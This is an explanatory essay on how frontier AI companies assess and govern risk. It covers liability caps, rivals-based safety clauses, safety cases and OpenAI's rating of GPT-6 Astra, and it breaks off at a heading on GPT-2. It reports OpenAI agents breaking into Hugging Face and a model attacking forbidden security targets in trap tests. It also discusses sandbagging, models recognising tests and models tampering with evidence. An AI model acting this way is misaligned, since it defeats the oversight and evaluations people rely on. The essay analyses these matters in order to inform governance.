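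Brundage and colleagues name two weaknesses of self-assessment. Developers cannot fully understand or anticipate the effects of their systems outside the company, and close-knit teams are prone to groupthink, in which people keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away.

There is some evidence that outside testers find problems developers miss. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies, tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. This shows that outside testing can be useful, but it is weaker evidence of how much developers miss overall, because they might have found some of the problems later.

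The other weakness is a conflict of interest. The company that decides whether a model is too dangerous to release also wants to sell it, and to do so before its rivals sell theirs. Brundage and colleagues warn that safety teams can be pressured to test less or to approve a model early so that it launches on time. Judgment can go wrong in this way even if nobody lies, as it did at NASA, where officials found a reason for each rule they relaxed on the Space Shuttle.

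Commercial incentives can also favour caution. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that a reputation for safety can attract customers and talented staff. A strong safety record can also limit the damage to a company's reputation after an incident. These incentives should work quite well for harms that a company would survive and have to pay for, but they work less well for harms much larger than the company.

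### When the harm is bigger than the company

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay the full damages they owe "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the company can lose no more than $100 million.

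We can apply this to an AI company with some invented numbers. Suppose it expects to earn $20 billion by releasing a model. The release has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion. The expected losses are then

Company: 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

Society: 1% × $5 trillion = $50 billion

The company expects to come out $10 billion ahead, so it releases the model. If the company's $20 billion is the only benefit, society expects to end up $30 billion worse off. On these figures, the company would release the model at any probability of disaster below 2%, but the release would benefit society only if the probability were below 0.4%.

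This conflict would remain even if the company estimated the risk perfectly and reported it honestly. With better tests, everyone would know that the risk is 1%, but the company would still gain by going ahead.

The cap on losses also reduces spending on safety. Suppose a safeguard costs $8 billion and halves the chance of disaster. It saves society $25 billion in expected harm but saves the company only $5 billion, so the company does not buy it.

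That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law required the safeguard, the company would buy it, because spending $8 billion would remove its entire $10 billion expected loss. This is why Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence. The company would still release the model, though, and leave society with $25 billion in expected harm. A court applying a negligence rule must also know what proper care is, and Brundage and colleagues point out that the standards for frontier AI are unsettled.

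Insurance could in principle make the company face the full cost. But a fair premium for $5 trillion of cover would be $50 billion, of which $40 billion would pay for harm the company would never have paid for itself, so it has little reason to buy the policy voluntarily. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considered forcing companies to insure or to hold enough assets. Such rules can undesirably shut out some smaller companies, and compulsory insurance can make companies less careful if the insurer cannot observe their precautions. Cover for AI may also be hard to find. According to Brundage and colleagues, some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether.

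The example leaves out a lot, most importantly the benefits to everyone else. If the model's users and the wider public gained more than $30 billion, perhaps through better medicines or cheaper services, society would also gain from the release. The company would then have made the right decision, though it had no financial reason to check whether society gained. The example also puts a price on deaths, which money cannot fully compensate, and assumes that somebody knows the probability.

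The company might be more careful than its accounts suggest, because its executives may care about their reputations and about other people, and a worldwide disaster would affect them and their families too. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* also reports that, in theory, capped losses can lead to too much precaution under certain conditions, though never where precautions reduce only the size of the harm. The conflict still remains, because other people's losses can continue past the point where the company's losses stop.

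### Nobody asked the people at risk

The calculation also adds everyone's gains and losses together, regardless of who gains and who loses. Customers can decide whether to buy an AI product, but a patient whose hospital loses power after an AI-assisted cyberattack had no such choice. Brundage and colleagues write that people outside the companies bear the risks of outcomes they have "little ability to scrutinize or contest". Large benefits do not fully answer this objection, because they may go to people other than those harmed.

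However, requiring everyone's consent would also rule out activities that are already accepted. Airlines don't get the agreement of every person living under a flight path, and aviation would end if they had to. Democracies usually deal with such risks by letting governments set limits, which people can challenge in court or at elections. So the objection supports public control over how much risk is acceptable, rather than a veto for each individual.

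It also separates two judgements that self-assessment combines: how likely a model is to cause harm, and how much risk the rest of the world should accept for the sake of the benefits. The developer's technical knowledge is valuable for the first judgement but gives the developer no special authority to make the second. Compton, for example, could not work out from physics how much risk from the atomic bomb tests was acceptable.

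### If we stop, will someone worse carry on?

AI companies answer much of this by saying that one company cannot prevent dangerous AI by stopping, because its rivals will continue whatever it does. If the careful developers stop, they argue, the careless ones will lead. A careful developer that stays at the frontier can at least build its own models safely.

The argument depends on whether the careful company replaces the careless one or joins it. Suppose a careful company's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless rival's has a 2% chance. If the careful company's success persuades the rival not to release, the risk falls from 2% to 1%. If both release and the risks are independent, the total rises to almost 3%. The careful company may also push its rival to move faster, which would raise the risk further.

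Any developer can use this argument, since any developer can believe it is the careful one. If five companies each judged themselves safer than the others, all five would have a reason to continue. Each would also be relying on its own assessment of its rivals, and it knows much less about them than about itself.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several companies wrote this reasoning into their safety frameworks through the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some existing level. That level can be the risk in a world without AI, the risk from last year's models or the risk from a competitor's current model. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models.

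Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. Under a broader clause from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate.

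OpenAI added a clause in April 2025 with stricter conditions. Before weakening its safeguards, it would have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released or developed such a model, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's policy of September 2025 allowed weaker security for a model that was no more capable than less secure public models.

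Anthropic and OpenAI gave a similar reason for their clauses. Once one company has released a dangerous ability without good safeguards, another company's safeguards can do little to reduce the total risk. For example, a terrorist refused by one chatbot can go to another. Strict safeguards also take time and money, though the companies do not openly give this as a reason in their frameworks.

Williams and colleagues reply that a company would struggle to show that its own safeguards had become pointless. It would have to measure the rival's model, and companies find it hard to measure even their own. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger safeguards while it was still unsure whether the model needed them. A company would also have to judge the rival's safeguards, some of which may be secret. Even if it got both right, a terrorist might not know about the rival's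 model, might find it difficult to use, or might achieve more by combining the two models.

The companies' reasoning is even weaker for accidental harms. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot that does the same endangers a second group of users. Williams and colleagues note that aviation companies do not get to relax their safety measures because a competitor has killed more people.

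They also worry about what happens when every company follows the same rule. The least careful company would effectively set the standard for all of them. Or standards could slip through many small changes, each of which looked harmless next to what rivals were already doing. OpenAI's conditions offer some protection, since under them OpenAI could never become the least careful company. But it could still drop to just above that company's level, and it would be relying on its own judgment of what that level was.

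### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic made a firmer commitment in its 2023 policy, saying it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

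Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It added that the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that it had hoped for, and in a statement reported by Firstpost, it also blamed the lack of effective regulation. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

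When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it also promised measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new policy provides for risk reports and external review. If these work well, outsiders could learn more about the company's reasoning than they did under the old pledge.

Critics thought this was a bad trade. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited the earlier policy with strengthening safeguards and prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. But he complained that Anthropic was now replacing hard commitments with "reasonable-to-us arguments", and that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

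A pause by one company might achieve little if its rivals took its place. But a promise to pause is meant to hold even when pausing would hurt the company, as it would under strong competition. The old pledge was also weaker than it looked, because Anthropic decided whether its safeguards were adequate and could rewrite the policy whenever it chose.

Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company can slow down alone unless regulators act. If they are right, that is a reason to give someone other than the developer a say in whether to slow down, because a company that can't do so alone will find it very hard to conclude that it should.

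## How does an AI company turn tests into a judgement of risk?

Under its safety framework, a company first describes how a model could cause severe harm and sets a capability threshold. It then tests the model, judges whether the safeguards are good enough, writes down its reasoning and decides whether to go ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all follow roughly this procedure, but differ on which dangers need a threshold and what should happen when a model reaches one.

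Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was still the foundation of its approach.

### From an imagined disaster to a threshold

Companies start with threat modelling. Usually with specialists, they work out the chain of events through which a model could contribute to a disaster, and ask which steps currently stop most people from causing one.

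OpenAI tracks a danger most closely if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route from the model to the harm, and a way to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be something that could not have been caused with the tools of 2021, and it must either happen immediately or be impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself currently qualify.

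These conditions keep the list short enough to test, but they leave out some important dangers. OpenAI has a separate research list for abilities that it cannot yet measure rigorously or that cause no direct harm. One is a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, which could make all the tracked dangers worse.

For cyberattacks, OpenAI sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many heavily defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

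Google DeepMind sets its "critical capability levels" at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by the main routes the company foresees. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but less severe.

Anthropic has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that have wide access inside important organisations, and AI that automates research, but none for cyberattacks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos anyway, so a company can act cautiously without a threshold, although outsiders then have no published standard to hold it to.

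### Ways to test a model

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the tests its members use. The one that takes the least work is comparing a new model with an older one. If the new model does consistently worse on biology questions than a model the company has already judged safe, it is probably no more dangerous. This works well for small models, but it cannot show that a model is safe if it outperforms all earlier ones.

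For a stronger model, developers can look for a bottleneck, a skill that experts think most would-be attackers need but lack. For example, if novices usually fail to make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory skills, a model that cannot help with laboratory work leaves that obstacle in place. This reasoning depends on the experts having identified the right bottleneck.

The most direct test simulates a large part of the attack. Researchers ask novices to carry out a safe version of the task, give some of them access to a model, and compare how many succeed with and without it. These trials are slow and expensive, but they measure what people can do with a model's help.

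Hong and colleagues published a trial of this kind in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without help from AI models. Four people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

The trial was too small to show that AI made no difference. So few people succeeded that one or two lucky or unlucky participants could have changed the result. Even if AI help had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would usually have missed it. Hong and colleagues also pooled the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval around that estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could have been anywhere from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

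A larger trial would narrow the interval, but the company would still have to judge whether the uplift crossed its threshold. OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires "meaningful" help for novices, and Anthropic's equivalent requires a model to "significantly help" them. Neither company defines these words as a number, so even if a perfect trial found an uplift of 1.4, the two could disagree about whether that was enough. The actual trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer models may help more.

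### Judging the safeguards

When a model reaches a threshold, the company has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards. These might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters that block harmful answers, and security against theft of the model. Google DeepMind considers how well these measures work, how widely it plans to release the model, and what similar models from other companies already allow. For a model at one of its critical levels, it also prepares a safety case.

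Safety cases come from industries where a single accident can kill many people. Britain required similar documents from nuclear plants and large chemical sites before it required them for offshore oil. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that each operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and new regulations soon required one. The operator had to identify the main hazards of its own platform and show that it controlled them, instead of only following general rules.

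*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three arguments a developer can use in a safety case for frontier AI. It can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The first argument is usually the easiest to support. OpenAI still relied on it in 2025, writing that its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. As models improve, developers have to rely on the other two arguments, which require them to predict how attackers and models will behave.

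In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A company would then have to make its safety argument while it could still prevent a dangerous ability from developing. That argument would be harder to make, because a half-trained model gives only limited evidence about the finished one. The value of the requirement would also depend largely on who could reject the safety case. British offshore operators need their regulator to accept theirs. If an AI company could accept its own, its reasoning would not be independently checked.

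A safety case can also give false comfort. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had largely assumed it was safe because it had flown for so long, and had missed serious fire hazards that a careful study should have found. This is a good reason to have somebody argue against a safety case before anyone approves it.

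### Writing the report and signing it

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. For each danger, Anthropic must describe its evidence, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also review its earlier decisions to use risky models internally. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

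Anthropic's experts draft the report, and other staff look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final decision. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose, the board and the trust must approve it too.

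At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the group. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of senior executives.

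| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; AI sabotage; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Main consequence of the most serious thresholds | Planned safeguards and a published account of the remaining risk | Safeguards during development as well as before release | Safeguards and a safety case before release, and for some dangers before risky internal use |
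| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance function |

The companies differ most over what they may do before release. If a Google DeepMind model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks, the company must protect the model from theft, but it does not have to apply its safeguards against misuse when it uses the model internally or trains it further. OpenAI must stop developing a model that reaches its Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's rule seems better suited to a model that can break into computer systems, because such a model could cause harm during training.

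### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI had to apply its rule to GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. After a few days of tests, the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments and limited network access. It also set up automated monitors to read Astra's written reasoning and trigger a response to risky actions. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company still described its evidence about Astra as preliminary.

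OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September, the first time it had given any model that rating, and set out its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen test material during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

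Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It built an attack that broke out of the browser's protective barrier when the browser opened a web file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of the operating system.

This is strong evidence that Astra could do serious damage, but weaker evidence that it could do so to "many" critical systems, as the threshold requires. OpenAI had to generalise from a few demanding tests, and it drew the more cautious conclusion.

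The evidence about safeguards is harder to interpret. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including filters and extra monitoring of suspicious accounts. The calculation shows only that a high refusal rate is not enough by itself.

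OpenAI also set traps to see whether its models would attack surrounding security systems when they faced very hard tasks. It based these tests on a July incident in which other OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

On this evidence, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It planned to release Astra widely but limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers at first, then offer them to more people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that its safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work.

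The procedure led OpenAI to find the danger before release, delay parts of the work, and tell the public about both. It is less clear that the company fully followed its own rule to halt development. It had paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls while holding back some larger runs. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it formally rated Astra as Critical. By then it had put new safety requirements in place. But its announcement of the rating gave no refusal rate or other score that a Critical model had to achieve, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether OpenAI set the pass mark before or after seeing the results.

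### What "cannot rule out" changes

A "cannot rule out" rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model is below the threshold, so when the tests are unclear, the company has to act as if the model might be dangerous. OpenAI tightened its controls on 7 August, more than three weeks before it decided that Astra was Critical. If it had waited for proof, it would have treated Astra as an ordinary High model during those weeks.

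A simple calculation shows why this can make sense. Suppose strict controls cost $1 billion, whether or not the model turns out to need them. Suppose also that working on a Critical model without them would cause $50 billion in harm on average, and that the controls would prevent all of it. The controls are then worth having whenever the chance that the model is Critical is above

$1 billion ÷ $50 billion = 2%.

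A company that waited until the chance reached 50% could accept almost $25 billion in expected harm to save $1 billion. The break-even point would be higher if the potential harm were smaller or the controls were more expensive. A company that reacted to every faint suspicion would waste a lot of money and delay useful products.

Other companies have adopted versions of the same idea. In October 2024 Anthropic began requiring a positive case that a model was far enough below its thresholds, partly because a fixed list of tests might miss new risks. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels so that it gets a warning before a model reaches them. It may raise an alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. That is reasonable if the original threshold was too low, but NASA loosened its rules on cracked turbine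 blades in much the same way.

The rule helps only if the tests are good enough to raise a doubt, and even then the developer decides when that doubt is resolved.

### What tests can miss

A model can fail a test even though it has the ability being tested. It may refuse to answer, or the testers may ask in the wrong way or give it poor tools. Google DeepMind recognises that outsiders may try much harder to draw out a model's abilities than the company does when it assesses risk, so it tries to test models with the extra tools and computing power that attackers might use. For AI research, it does not expect anyone to try harder than it does, so it can also look at how much its own work has sped up. Only seven of the twelve company policies that METR compared included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

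General test scores can also miss a new kind of ability. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that learns to operate a computer but scores lower than its predecessors on traditional tests. Comparing scores would wrongly suggest that this model was safer, so developers need experts to work out what the new ability makes possible.

A harder problem arises if the model can tell when it is being tested. It might then deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than usual. Under OpenAI's framework, the company can respond to sandbagging by finding a way of testing that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's real ability. The second option is difficult to apply because it is hard to tell how much ability a model is hiding.

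The same doubt applies to the traps that OpenAI set for Astra. Astra's perfect record might mean that it stays within limits far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could also mean that Astra recognised some of the traps. The result would be more convincing if Astra behaved just as well when nothing suggested it was being tested.

Anthropic accepts that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, Anthropic wants developers to consider whether AI systems have tampered with the evidence.

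### When the threshold itself is vague

Even perfect tests would not help if nobody agreed on which results made a risk unacceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often define unacceptable risk with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

Anthropic has tried to give one threshold numbers. Its threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible main cause. In Anthropic's example, normal progress makes AI development nine times as effective over a year, through a threefold increase in computing and a threefold improvement in methods. Doubling the speed means fitting two years of this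 progress into one, which gives

9 × 9 = 81 times.

This is much clearer than "dramatic acceleration" alone, but it still has gaps. Anthropic compares the new speed with the speed it would expect without much help from AI, which nobody can observe once every researcher uses AI. The company also revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026. In July it clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed steady. It reasoned, sensibly, that steady progress may well remain steady. Still, a company that can redefine a threshold as its models approach it has a lot of control over whether they cross it.

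A company can word its testing policy vaguely in good faith, because precise rules can lock in poor tests. When Anthropic stopped specifying some of its test methods in 2024, it explained that new research could quickly make them outdated. It had also found that testing every three months pushed its teams to test often when they could have tested more thoroughly. A good compromise would be to keep the long-term policy flexible but publish the exact tests and pass marks for each model before running them.

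### Auditors inside the company

One remedy is an internal audit team, which checks whether the company's rules and controls work and reports directly to the board. Such teams are standard in listed companies and financial firms. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) considered their use in frontier AI.

They describe audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of the people who make the decisions. For Astra, auditors of the model might repeat the tests of its refusals. Auditors of the surrounding systems would check whether the monitors stop a dangerous task, and auditors of the decision-making would ask who set the pass mark for the safeguards, and when.

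Gomez and colleagues think that model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but also cost the most, delay releases and go out of date quickly. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and stay useful for longer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a company that ran yearly audits would release about three models between them. They suggest auditing different things at different intervals, and combining a permanent chief auditor with outside specialists. To do this well, auditors need access to sensitive information, which creates another way for secrets to leak.

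Internal audit looks most useful for catching a company that does not follow its own rules. Auditors could have told OpenAI's board whether each paused activity met the new security requirements before it resumed. They are less useful if the rules allow too much risk, and they still depend on the company for their jobs. Large banks had internal auditors before the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures about once a year, but the review does not assess whether its decisions were good.

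### Grading the frameworks

Outside groups have tried to measure how good the frameworks are. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. Stelling and colleagues published a score for each company on each criterion, with supporting quotations and their reasoning.

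Anthropic had the highest score in the study, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Most companies scored close to zero on plans to look for unknown risks, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. A company that copied the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

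Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Their standard came from mature industries and closely follows a proposal by Campos and others, some of whom also worked on the grading. A score of 18% therefore does not mean that a company does only 18% of what safety requires. The study also predates the current versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies.

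In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies on more than their written policies. It collected public evidence and survey answers covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. For their safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C.

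Like Stelling and colleagues, the panel put Anthropic first and wanted measurable thresholds. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute judged frameworks under the same four headings as the earlier study. The overall grades also partly reflect the institute's own views, since one of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

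Neither grading can show whether a company judged a particular model correctly, because a company can misread its tests or make a careful decision however detailed its policy is. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before OpenAI had to decide what to do about Astra.

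## How does a company learn by releasing in steps?

No set of tests covers everything people will ask a model to do, so some faults appear only in use. Iterative deployment is a way to find them while few people can be hurt.

The company first gives the model to a small group, such as its own staff or a few customers, and monitors what happens. If someone finds a fault, the company pauses or restricts the model before the fault does more damage. It then uses the failure to build a test that shows whether a fix has worked and whether later models have the same problem. When the model passes, the company lets more people use it and keeps monitoring it.

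A company can repeat this loop with a single model, offering it to more and more people, or with a series of models, each more capable than the last. Lessons carry over easily when the model stays the same, but they are less reliable when a stronger model replaces it. Much of the disagreement about iterative deployment is over how much less reliable they become.

### OpenAI's case for releasing early

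OpenAI argued in March 2025 that theory alone cannot predict how AI systems will go wrong, so at some point developers have to test them in the real world. If progress is continuous, as OpenAI now expects, it is better to first discover a type of fault in a weak system than in a strong one. Early release also gives society time to adapt and lets people enjoy the benefits sooner.

The argument for releasing in steps would fail if progress came in one sudden leap to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a human can. Developers would then learn little about AGI from weaker systems. The most they could do is practice, by treating each weak system as far more dangerous than it looked. OpenAI therefore claims that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety" only if progress is continuous. It also accepts that some future models may be too risky for wide release.

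### When the next system is different

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubts that OpenAI's systems will change gradually enough (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that several jumps have already happened, and suggests GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 as examples. He worries most about a future jump that makes existing safeguards fail just as models become dangerous enough for the failure to matter. He thinks both could well happen at once, because the models' greater ability may be what defeats the safeguards.

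Even steady progress can produce sudden changes in what a model can do. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and that success at one step does not affect the others. If a model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, and its successor 95% of the time, their chances of completing the attack are

0.80¹⁰ ≈ 11% and 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

A modest improvement at each step has made the whole attack more than five times as likely to succeed. A company that saw the first model fail at nearly nine in ten attacks could easily underestimate the second model.

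However, incomplete lessons from one model can still be useful, and a company can take smaller steps by giving each new model to fewer people at first. Thezvi himself supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, provided that companies also use it "to figure out when to stop". He would let companies move faster with models that stay on their own servers, because they can still switch those models off. The dispute is therefore mainly about how far a company may relax because the last step went well.

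### Speeding up the race

Thezvi's second objection would hold even if progress were perfectly smooth. He calls the launch of ChatGPT a "starting gun" that set off a huge increase in AI spending and brought OpenAI a lot of money and attention. Rivals can also learn from a released model, and they may copy the habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready.

A release that speeds up the whole industry undermines part of OpenAI's argument, because it leaves society with less time to adapt to the next system. Competition can also shorten the time between releases. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would "pull up some releases", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*.

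A developer could reply that rivals would soon have released something similar anyway. This is often plausible, but least so when a launch surprises everyone, as ChatGPT's did. The objection is also much weaker against small trials, which can teach a company a lot without attracting investors or alarming competitors.

### Users as test subjects

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public" and that no other industry could get away with it. He warned that gradual rollouts might expose people to harmful abilities that the company had not yet dealt with.

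Comparing the release of AI in steps to how other industries learn overstates the similarity. Carmakers improved airbags by studying real accidents, and drug companies try new medicines on volunteers, who know they are in a trial that a regulator usually had to approve. Someone whose chatbot changes overnight has rarely agreed to anything so specific, and the victims of another person's misuse have not agreed at all.

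Every new product has some unknown faults, and a small release exposes fewer people to them than a large one. This justifies small early steps, but it does not excuse a company for letting users find a fault that it could have found itself. So for each failure, we need to ask whether better testing would have caught it first.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first tried releasing in steps with GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects. It announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) but released only a much smaller version, because people might use the full one to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

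In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, which meant publishing a family of models gradually and studying the effects of each. The smallest version had 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that the gaps between releases gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

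Researchers at Cornell University used the time to ask people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. But a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

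OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a useful detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. To see why, suppose that a machine wrote 10,000 out of a million posts. A detector that is 95% accurate on both kinds of post would flag 9,500 of the machine's posts, along with 49,500 written by people.

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged it could not know about every threat. Much of its best evidence came from partners who studied the larger models privately, rather than from the public's use of the smaller ones. The staged release helped mainly by giving these partners time to do that work.

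Releasing GPT-2 in stages gave OpenAI little power to correct a mistake, because the company could not recall a version once it had published the weights. It also could not have held GPT-2 back for long on its own. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own versions, although some other developers had chosen to copy its staged approach.

### What did GPT-2 show?

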